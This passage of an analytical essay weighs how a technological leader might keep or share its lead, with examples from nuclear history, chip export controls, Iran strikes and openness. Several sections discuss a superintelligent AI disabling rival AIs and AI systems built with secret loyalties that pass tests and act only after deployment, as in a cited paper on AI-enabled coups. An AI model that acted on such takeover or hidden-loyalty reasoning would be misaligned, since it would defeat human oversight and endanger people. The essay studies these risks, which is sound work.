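This episode is poor evidence that a leader can persuade others to accept its control, though neither government negotiated very sincerely. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb, and by the middle of 1946 both sides were using the talks partly for propaganda. The episode does show how hard it is to divide the risks of a transition fairly when only one side has the weapon. When the American monopoly ended, the United States planned a huge military build-up, and Stalin, now more confident, supported North Korea's plan to invade the South.

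### How long a lead is enough

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned the question of dominance into a simple calculation. They asked whether the future would contain one superintelligent AI or several, which they called the polarity problem. Their model uses three lengths of time:

- the attack time, which the leader needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival;
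- the defence time, which the rival needs to prepare a defence that would stop it;
- the lag, which is how much later the rival starts.

The leader wins if its attack time is shorter than the rival's lag plus its defence time. Suppose the rival is 15 days behind, the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 3. The rival's defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack, and both survive. If the rival is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, the leader can strike on day 6, long before the rival starts preparing its defence.

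Nobody would know these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treated them as averages with some random variation. They used a standard deviation of 3 for the lag and 1 for the defence time. For the attack time, they used 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. With these values, the leader's chance of ending up alone is about 0.3 percent in the first case and almost 100 percent in the second.

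This calculation favours the leader. A rival that can defend itself as quickly as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later. The model also assumes that both AIs take equally long to become capable enough to attack or defend, so the result depends on how far apart they start and not on how long they take.

A leader that can win might still decide not to try. Suppose winning is worth 10 to it, leaving the rival alone is worth 6, and attacking without success is worth 5. It should then attack if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If the rival could retaliate so severely that a failed attack was worth 0, the leader would need a chance above 60 percent. This roughly quantifies Sandberg's condition about desperate counterattacks. A group that cannot win may still be safer if it can make a failed attack very bad for the attacker.

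More rivals also make domination harder. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of beating each of five rivals, and the chances are independent, it has only a 59 percent chance of beating them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein found that uncertainty about who is ahead makes an AI more likely to defend itself than to attack. This finding complicates Sandberg's advice that the players be open with one another. Openness would help those behind notice a sudden jump, but it could also show the leader that it was far enough ahead to win.

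The model fits states less well than AIs because it treats an attack as a single decisive event. After July 1945, the Soviet Union lagged 49 months behind the United States in nuclear weapons. The American attack time in the model would be longer than that, because even in 1949 the United States did not have a force that could permanently disable the Soviet Union. An AI that could copy itself, or disable its rivals' computers through the internet, might need far less time.

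Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein preferred a world with several superintelligences to one ruled by a single AI. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single ruling AI would then have a 10 percent chance of being friendly. With a hundred AIs, about ten would be friendly, and they might protect humans by forming alliances. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledged that long wars between the AIs could kill human bystanders. Ten friendly AIs would also be little help if the other ninety agreed to ignore them.

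### Withholding chips

Computer chips are the clearest current example of a leader denying inputs to those behind. Companies need many thousands of advanced chips to train a leading AI model, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. The American chip designer Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower connections between chips, and in October 2023 the government restricted that too.

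In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these H800 chips. The restriction pushed its engineers to become more efficient, and they wrote special software to make up for the slow connections. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that year that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even with skilled engineers, a country with such a shortage is limited in how many models it can train and how many people can use them.

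Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called US export controls on chips a failure in May 2025. He said they had driven Chinese customers to local suppliers and cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent. Huang had an interest in selling more chips, but the mechanism he described is plausible. Suppose a country that can import chips would take ten years to build its own industry, because it has little reason to hurry. If a ban makes it spend more and finish in six, the leader gains an advantage for six years and then faces a rival whose supply it can no longer cut off. The ban makes sense if the advantage matters most during those six years.

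In late 2026 the best Chinese models with openly available weights were some months behind the strongest American ones. The controls have therefore not stopped China, but we can't tell from this how much smaller the gap would have been without them. Older attempts to keep technology from spreading also had mixed results. China kept silk-making secret for centuries. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people still smuggled the designs to Europe and the United States.

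Amodei made chip controls part of a larger plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), two years before he called for a slowdown. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for powerful AI, move quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its remaining opponents would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

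Amodei's plan offers more to those behind than simple denial does, but a government that accepted it would face the problem the Soviet Union faced in 1946. It would give up its chance of catching up before it received the benefits, and by then the coalition would have no reason to fear it. Sharing a large part of the benefits before anyone stopped competing would make the offer more believable, but it would also shrink the coalition's lead.

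Those behind can withhold things too, so when each side depends on something the other makes, neither can cut off supplies without risking retaliation. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products and weapons need. Within weeks it had agreed to suspend them for a year, while the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely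 exportable, but the draft suggests that China now thinks it has AI technology worth withholding.

Withholding technology can also divide the group that does it. Nvidia loses sales when the American government restricts its chips, and the government itself has wavered. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved customers in China the H200, a much stronger chip than the ones it had been allowed to export. The government would take a quarter of the revenue.

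### The risks of being in control

Strict policing requires surveillance that is hard to end, because the danger that justifies it never goes away. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagined an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for signs that the wearer is making a forbidden weapon. If 8,000 of the eight billion people in his world would use a cheap nuclear weapon, even a system that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would miss 80 attackers and accuse about 800,000 innocent people. A careful authority would investigate before punishing anyone, but would need an enormous staff, or AI that it trusted to judge people.

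Surveillance that can find hidden weapons can also be used to find political opponents. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control might allow a singleton to prevent every internal challenge and so last forever. He described this as a possible feature of any singleton, but it is most worrying in a bad one. Today, other countries can overtake a badly governed state, invade it, take in its emigrants, or show its people a better way to live. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in each generation that the world's rulers become tyrants, and that nobody can remove them afterwards. The chance of permanent tyranny within ten generations is then about 40 percent. A good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving a variety of societies within it, as Bostrom suggested, but later rulers might undo this.

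Even a well-meaning authority can make a lasting mistake. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have allowed individual countries to run power plants on "denatured" nuclear fuel, in the belief that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that making such fuel is technically impossible. If the plan had gone into force, the authority in charge of preventing atomic war would have been supplying bomb material to many countries. Scientists outside the authority might have noticed the error, but the plan would have given the authority control of all dangerous research.

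The people in control may also turn on one another. Sandberg expected the strains to be largest among them. Suppose two members of the group are at 1,000 and 900, and two people behind are at 100 and 90. The ratio is the same in both pairs, but the difference is 100 in the leading pair and 10 in the other. If everyone doubles, the differences become 200 and 20. Envy might depend more on the ratio, in which case the leading pair would feel extra strain only if its stronger member also grew faster. Either way, a large enough absolute difference might let one member overpower the other.

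A split would weaken the leading group if progress depends on having many different specialists. Sandberg guessed in his September essay that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely is between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. If a group just large enough split in two, neither half could sustain progress alone, and those behind would have time to catch up.

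The American atomic monopoly produced a split of this kind. Britain had paused its own bomb programme during the war and joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. In August 1946 the US Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation, and Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. Tighter American control over the secret did not prevent another country, although a friendly one, from becoming a nuclear power.

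A smaller faction might instead seize the whole lead. Anyone who seizes a government today needs the help of many people, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that were secretly loyal to them, and these systems might pass every test and act on that loyalty only after an army had deployed them. A few people could also keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

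No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people a government relies on. But a leader that sets out to control everyone else would build many of the tools a coup requires, such as mass surveillance and AI that can use force. It would also want to keep its best systems secret from its rivals, which would leave fewer people inside the group who could notice a plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. The last measure would make it harder for one faction to take over, but each additional institution would be another place where the technology could leak to those behind.

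## Neutralising the threat

A leader that relies on control has to keep finding every hidden workshop, so it may prefer to remove the people or equipment that could hurt it. As Sandberg pointed out, goodwill lowers the risk of a terror attack but never removes it. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1 percent a year, and generous aid cuts it to 0.2 percent. Over a century, the chance of at least one attack falls from 63 percent to 18 percent, which is still high if a single attack could destroy the leader.

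Neutralising everyone outside the leading group would not eliminate the risk, because the group has dangerous people of its own. Sandberg thought any sufficiently advanced and violent civilisation would have this problem, however equal its members were. If one person in a million would use a cheap weapon of mass destruction, as in Bostrom's example, a leading group of 100 million would contain about 100 such people, all with better technology than anyone outside it. Attacking outsiders makes more sense when the danger comes from a particular state or organisation, and most real proposals have been for attacks on such targets.

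The possible methods differ in what they remove. Controlling people, by policing them or steering them away from dangerous ideas, leaves them able to change their minds. Sabotage destroys a weapon or a factory but spares the people who know how to rebuild it. Altering minds removes the wish to attack, and killing removes the attacker. The leader has to keep repeating the milder methods, but the harsher, longer-lasting ones give everyone else more reason to be afraid.

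### Who is next

Sandberg's first objection concerned the groups just below the leader, who might see an attack on the weakest and fear for themselves. Step by step, it works like this:

1. The leader destroys a weak group because some of its members might one day build a terrible weapon.
2. Stronger groups find out.
3. They conclude that the leader acted because of what the victims could do, and not because of anything they had done.
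4. The stronger groups could do more harm than the victims, so the leader has even more reason to attack them.
5. They arm, form an alliance or strike while they still can.
6. The leader foresees this, and either leaves the weak group alone or has to attack everyone at once.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and three other groups have 60, 40 and 20. Together the three have 120, enough to restrain the leader. If the leader destroys the weakest, the other two have only 100 between them. They should therefore defend the weakest group even if they care nothing for its members.

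An attack may not lead onlookers to act against the leader, for several reasons. The leader may disguise the attack as an accident. Onlookers may not fear for themselves if they blame a quarrel between the leader and the victims, or if they are allies whom the leader visibly needs. They may also be too weak to act, or each may wait for the others to go first.

Such breaks have happened in past attacks on nuclear programmes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann noted in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria but left Algeria's alone, partly because Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war. After the Iraqi raid in 1981, Libya wanted to retaliate by attacking Israel's nuclear plant and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither was interested. The chain is most likely to hold if the leader attacks people merely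 for being capable, since that reason applies to everyone. A promise to stop after the first victim would not reassure the others much, because nobody could enforce it.

The leader would also lose people who are useful to it. Suppose its capability grows by 5 percent a year, and half a percentage point of that comes from the ideas and work of those who have fallen behind. If it wipes them out, it will be about a fifth less capable after 50 years than if it had let them live. That loss may be worth accepting to survive, but it also makes the leader easier to overtake if another rival appears.

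Secret methods carry their own risk. If people discover that the leader has been altering minds, the victims' friends will want revenge, and nobody can be sure that the leader hasn't changed their own opinions. Even people the leader has left alone would then have a reason to fight it.

Sandberg's last objection was that a group that becomes paranoid cannot stop, and he called paranoia "a memetic cancer", meaning a harmful idea that keeps spreading. An attack gives the survivors a motive for revenge, which gives the leader more reason to suspect them. If they keep quiet, the leader cannot tell whether they have given up or are working in secret. Iraq's experience fits this description. Fuhrmann lists the Israeli raid of 1981, American bombing of many nuclear sites in 1991, missile strikes on an enrichment plant in 1993, and an American and British campaign in 1998. In 2003 the United States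 and its allies invaded, largely to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Suspicion was not the only cause of these attacks, since Iraq had also invaded Kuwait and obstructed inspectors.

### The Soviet Union

For four years after 1945, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without facing atomic retaliation. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, thought the country should use this advantage while it lasted. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected Stalin to give in. He later denied having supported a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted it and said he did not repent. He explained that nobody can make a serious threat without being prepared to carry it out.

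The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made the question more urgent in Washington. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested in a speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. President Truman then said in a radio address that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

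The government had already rejected the idea in secret. In April 1950 officials under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, completed a strategy paper known as NSC-68. NSC-68 considered war as one of four courses and concluded that an atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant, it said, and responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". It recommended a rapid military build-up instead.

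The military reason depended on how strong the United States was in 1950. A leader that could disarm its rival in an afternoon would have only the moral reason not to do so. Russell's case looks weaker now, because both sides had nuclear weapons for decades without using them against each other. But they came close in 1962, and we can't judge how large the danger was from a single lucky outcome.

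### China

President Kennedy faced a much weaker opponent in China. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, considered doing about China's nuclear programme. The head of the American arms control agency remembered Kennedy wondering aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants.

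In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military commanders, listed ways to put pressure on China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman and a famously aggressive bomber commander, nevertheless called overt military force unrealistic. He thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China quickly gave way or the fighting spread. In July Kennedy's envoy raised the matter in Moscow, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed it and predicted that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained.

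Kennedy then discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down, and he didn't want another fiasco like the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing by Cuban exiles in 1961. Separately, a Pentagon official had asked the Joint Chiefs in July to plan conventional air strikes. They finished the plan in December, after Kennedy's death. They also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants, probably because the conventional plan required so many flights.

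Robert Johnson, a State Department specialist on East Asia, asked whether any of this was necessary. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power. Chinese leaders would probably remain cautious because American weapons could reach China and theirs could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he examined four kinds of attack: American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents inside China, and a parachute drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. He thought the Americans might not know where all the nuclear plants were, and that destroying the known ones would delay China by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

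Robert Johnson's warning about intelligence was more justified than he knew. American analysts believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. In fact, Baotou made materials for nuclear fuel, and the bomb used highly enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson had said might be impossible to complete. The Lanzhou plant began producing satisfactory material in January 1964. A successful raid on Baotou alone might have interrupted later supplies, but it would have left Lanzhou, the most important plant, untouched.

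On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided it was better to let China test its bomb than to attack without provocation, and he agreed. Soviet diplomats again refused to cooperate, and the test took place on 16 October. The title of The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson most of the credit. But Burr and Richelson could not establish whether the president had read the study, and they thought the Soviet refusal, the coming election and his wish to avoid war with China all helped prevent an attack.

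They concluded that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. The bomb did not lead Mao to attack his neighbours, and Kennedy's fears turned out to be much less accurate than the forecasts of the State Department and the CIA. But Robert Johnson had listed one real advantage of an attack, that it would give India and Japan less reason to build their own bombs. Leaders in both countries considered building them after the Chinese test, and India set off a nuclear device in 1974. In this case, some of the groups next in line were more afraid of China, the intended target, than of the United States, the leader.

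### What the record of attacks adds

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It compares these cases statistically with the many in which nobody planned an attack. Three conditions made an attack or a serious plan for one more likely: the two states had fought violently before, the target was highly autocratic, and the two had very different foreign policy interests.

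The estimated coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If earlier fighting made no difference, an estimate this far from zero would appear by chance about five times in a thousand. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and got the same result. The rerun confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the data set includes every secret plan.

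The finding suggests that the "who is next" chain is less likely to start among states. Governments have mainly targeted old enemies, so a country on good terms with the attacker has had some reason to feel safe. A leader worried about unknown lunatics would not have such a clear rule for whom to spare.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation deters states from attacking. This seems to conflict with the decision on China, where both worries mattered. The reason may be that the data set includes serious plans as well as actual attacks, so a case stays in the data even if fear of retaliation stops the raid at the last moment. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and then cancelled it.

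A wide gap may make the stronger side more willing to attack. *Unfair fights* (Schub, 2017) argued that the danger of preventive war is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak state that is starting to rise, and found support for this in cases where a rival was pursuing nuclear weapons. The paper also argued that a larger initial gap reduces the shift in power needed to break a peaceful bargain. This fits Powell's condition, under which a less destructive war can be triggered by a smaller shift in power. If the target is so weak that the war would destroy only 2 percent of the prize, a shift of just over 2 percentage points is enough, compared with more than 50 if the war would destroy a third.

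This applies only if the weak side has some chance of rising. A single weapon of mass destruction can give it that chance, even if the gap in everything else keeps growing. A cross-national analysis published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked increases as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons and falls sharply once it has them. Other governments may therefore learn from every attack to finish their bombs quickly and in secret.

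### Iran

In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. But Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade, and could have moved towards a bomb if it had chosen to. Israel attacked on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan.

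Officials soon disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that a classified report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at "maybe a few months", while the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years, according to Al Arabiya's *US strikes degraded Iran's nuclear program by one to two years* (2025). They disagreed partly about what to measure. A country can lose buildings that take years to replace and still be months from a bomb if it has kept its uranium and some of its centrifuges.

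The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026), they aimed mainly at conventional military targets, though Israel also hit several important nuclear facilities. Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reported in May that American analysts had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon. They had estimated that the 2025 attack caused a delay of up to a year. The new attacks also killed civilians, and Iran fired on Dimona, the town beside Israel's main nuclear site. Iranian state television called this retaliation for an attack on Natanz.

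The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, was more positive about the results. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the strikes severely set back Iran's ability to make weapons, partly by killing people central to the work. Both assessments could be right if the attacks damaged expertise and workshops more than the uranium. Killing specialists may delay a programme longer than wrecking machines would, but the survivors can train others.

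The attacks also made it harder to know what was left. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could previously visit Iran's declared sites and measure its uranium. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the agency's head had indicated his inspectors would return to the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran. In late October he was still asking for access. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day Israel first attacked, and the agency can't establish how much uranium there is now or where it is. If Iran enriched 440.9 kilograms further, it could make roughly ten bombs.

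The Belfer Center at Harvard had warned that attacks can drive a nuclear programme underground and leave outsiders with a false sense of security. The attacks on Iran left outsiders uncertain, which is a reason to attack again. This is close to what Sandberg meant by having no stopping point, although the interim deal shows that even an attacker with strong suspicions may negotiate.

### Punishing people for what they might do

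NSC-68 warned about what launching a surprise attack would do to Americans. A simpler objection is that most of the people attacked would have done nothing wrong. Self-defence normally permits harming someone who is attacking or preparing to attack, but not killing everyone who lives near that person or resembles them. If one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, a leading group that destroyed a population of ten million would kill about ten potential attackers, who might have changed their minds, and nearly ten million other people.

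Altering people's minds would leave them less able to object if the leader mistreated them later, though it may look humane because everyone survives. Persuasion is different because the listener can still disagree. If the altered people said they were grateful, their gratitude would not justify the treatment, since the leader would have produced it by the same means as their obedience.

Defenders of neutralising can reply that, if the stakes are high enough, accepting this objection would put too many lives at risk. Suppose a hostile group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of building a weapon that would kall all eight billion people on Earth. That is an expected eight million deaths. If an attack that killed 10,000 people would remove the danger, it is hard to justify making the rest of humanity bear the risk. The philosopher Michael Walzer, who gives great weight to the rights of civilians, made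 a similar exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities while it stood alone and a Nazi victory seemed close, but not once the danger had passed.

This reply depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the chance is really one in a million, the danger amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, fewer than the attack would cause. The estimate comes from the leader, which is frightened and stands to gain from the attack. Kennedy, who was intelligent and had the best information available, still greatly overestimated the danger from China. The attack also creates risks. If it added a 1 in 500 chance of an equally deadly war, it would do twice as much harm as it prevented.

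Those behind can make the same calculation about the leader, which is usually the group most able to kill everyone else. If a small chance of catastrophe justified an attack, both sides would be entitled to attack first. Walzer avoided this by requiring the danger to be close as well as terrible. The traditional legal test is similar. In 1841 the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation.

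It is hard to meet that requirement and still attack successfully. According to Fuhrmann, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main plant, and neither was about to have a bomb. Israel could delay each programme by destroying a single building, but it could not claim that a nuclear attack was imminent. Iran in 2025 was much closer to a weapon and had many sites. A leader that waits for clear evidence may have too many targets to destroy, while one that attacks early will more often kill people who were never going to hurt it.

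The appeal to catastrophe is therefore most convincing when the leader has good evidence about a particular weapon and can destroy it with few deaths. Fuhrmann puts the death toll of the 1981 raid at ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. People can reasonably disagree about whether the raid was justified, but killing eleven people to destroy a reactor is very different from exterminating a population or rewriting its members' minds.

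## Openness and shared gains

The leader can speed ahead, control the others or neutralise them without anyone's agreement. It could also make a deal with them in which each side lets the other see what it is building and the leader shares its gains. A leader that did both might still speed ahead, but the others would have more warning of what it was doing and less reason to stop it.

### Openness against secret jumps

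Groups with unequal capabilities can restrain one another only if they learn of threats in advance. Suppose three groups have capabilities of 100, 90 and 80, and the strongest has a plan that will take it to 400 in four years. If the others know about the plan, they have four years to copy it, bargain over it or join forces to prevent it. If they learn of it only when it is complete, they have a combined capability of 170 against the leader's 400. Any of the three might be planning such a jump, and none wants to be one of the two left behind. Sandberg concluded that "a mutual openness policy would be desirable for all players", though he allowed that some might have reasons for caution.

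Groups that are behind can also use openness to show that they are not secretly building a weapon, which gives the leader less reason to attack them.

A group that is confident it can pull far ahead unnoticed has less reason to agree to mutual openness, because it would be giving up a likely victory. Such an agreement is therefore easiest to arrange while nobody knows who would win.

Sandberg used the phrase "weapon of openness", which goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr had failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill that the world needed more openness to live with nuclear weapons. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued in his essay *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that a democracy gains more strength from openness than its enemies gain by reading what it publishes.

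His reason was that technology advances when people try new ideas and eliminate errors, and secrecy slows both. In a secret project, an outsider has trouble getting others to consider a strange idea. Some errors are "cherished", meaning powerful people have staked money or reputation on them. Critics can attack such an error at meetings and in journals when science is open, but in a secret project the result depends on who has more political influence.

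Kantrowitz found support in a complaint by Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States. Inman objected to public research on cryptography, partly because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Only a handful of mathematicians around the world were doing this research, so the NSA apparently expected them to find things that other countries' secret programmes would miss. Kantrowitz asked whether the NSA's own secret programme might be missing things too.

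If Kantrowitz was right that openness speeds up the country that practises it, a leader has a selfish reason to be open even when nobody else is, and secret projects should fall behind in the long run. But a group working in secret may need only a few years to jump ahead. Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a short time in a new organisation, before people learn to use it for their own advancement, and gave the scientific organisations of the Second World War as an example. His broader evidence is that technology developed fastest in the most open countries, but those countries may have had other advantages. If he was right, openness may also help a leader pull further ahead.

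In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the novelist and physicist David Brin treated openness as a check on those who watch others. He expected cameras and databases to spread whatever the law said, so he thought it mattered most who had access to them. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. Only the police can see the pictures in the first city, while any citizen can see them in the second, which also has cameras in its police stations. A leading group that inspected everyone else but kept its own laboratories closed would hold the same position in the world as the police in the first city.

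Brin's remedy works best between parties of similar strength. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that information is worth more to people who already have power. Those behind might watch the leader build a weapon and be unable to do anything about it.

### Capabilities and intentions

Openness might reveal a group's capabilities or its intentions. Capabilities are easier to check because they usually require buildings, equipment, electricity and tests. Intentions leave fewer traces, since the same laboratory can work on vaccines or on pathogens. They can also change faster. A new government can change its plans in a day, while a reactor takes years to build.

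A hostile group can also make the same promises of peace as a peaceful one. Suppose the leader thinks a group is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. If all groups of both kinds would promise peace, the leader learns nothing from the promise. Now suppose that 90 percent of peaceful groups would admit inspectors, but only 30 percent of hostile groups would, because they have more to hide. If the group admits inspectors, the chance that it is peaceful rises from 50 to 75 percent. An action reveals intentions only if a hostile group would lose more by taking it than a peaceful group would.

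Even perfect knowledge of the leader's present intentions would not solve the commitment problem, because the groups behind it fear what it will choose to do once it is stronger. Checking capabilities helps more, because a group that lacks a weapon cannot use one, whatever it wants. But Sandberg's lunatic with a homemade bomb would never sign an openness agreement, and a government that opened all its own laboratories could still not know what every citizen was doing.

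### What openness gives away

Openness can also spread dangerous knowledge and help rivals catch up at a bad moment. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separated openness about science and source code from openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because they have different effects.

His main worry was that sharing science and code would make the final stage of a race closer, leaving the front-runner without the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted it to use for safety work. A lead also matters if a safe AI runs more slowly than an unsafe one, since only a team that is far enough ahead could use the safe one without losing its lead.

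Openness also increases the number of teams that might go ahead without safeguards. If each team near the front has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two teams and 88 percent with twenty.

Bostrom accepted that openness would make it less likely that one group would keep all the benefits of advanced AI, but he used a simple model to show how it might also make a surprise by a small group more likely. In the model, an advanced AI requires five key ideas, and in a given period a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. A team of ten such researchers has a 65 percent chance of finding each. If everyone works in secret and has to find all five, the team succeeds about 12 percent of the time and the lone researcher only once in 100,000. If everyone publishes and four of the ideas are already public, the team has a 65 percent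 chance of finding the last one and the lone researcher has a 10 percent chance. Openness therefore reduces the team's advantage from more than 10,000 to one to less than seven to one.

This matters only if the last idea is enough by itself. If winning also takes enormous computing power, a lone researcher who has the idea still cannot use it, and openness favours whoever owns the most computers. Bostrom did not know whether ideas or computing power would be the bottleneck.

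Openness about capabilities gives away less technical knowledge, but it can show others when to act. Bostrom pointed out that it would help a government see exactly when and where to take over an AI project. A foreign enemy could use the same information to choose a target, and Stalin's government feared inspectors in 1946 partly because of this. Openness can also lengthen the period when the leader is vulnerable. If the leader needs eight years to reach a safe region and others notice only after six that it is pulling away, it is in danger for two years, but telling them at the start would extend that to all eight.

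A leader may be safer if it shares its technology as well as announcing it, because the groups behind it will then expect to lose less ground. Bostrom cited a model in which greater transparency about capabilities tends to make a race more dangerous, even when it reveals nothing about how to build AI.

He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and how it is run, since competitors who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to rush. He suggested that a project could share its science and code early on, when the information would spread anyway, and stop sharing near the end. But he noted that if a project can stop being open whenever it likes, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

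### Making a promise to share binding

A leader could discourage attacks by promising rivals a share of its gains, which they would lose if they attacked. Suppose the leader's project will be worth 100 if it succeeds, and sabotaging it would leave a rival with 15. A 20 percent share is worth 20 to the rival if the leader keeps its promise and nothing otherwise, so the rival should leave the project alone if it thinks the chance of the leader keeping its promise is above 75 percent. With a 40 percent share, a chance above 37.5 percent is enough. A larger share can therefore make up for some distrust, but it also gives the leader more to gain by breaking its promise.

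One way to spread the gains is to let people everywhere buy shares in the leading company. Bostrom (2025) proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies should develop AGI, with foreign citizens and governments, including rivals, free to invest. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and any one country's holding might be capped at, say, 20 percent. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose special taxes on them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom noted that a project owned by the United States alone would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people. He later called his model "basically the status quo", because investors can already buy shares in several large AI developers and their suppliers.

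The host government is the party most able to break this promise, and it could easily cite national security as its reason. Bostrom suggested several ways to discourage it:

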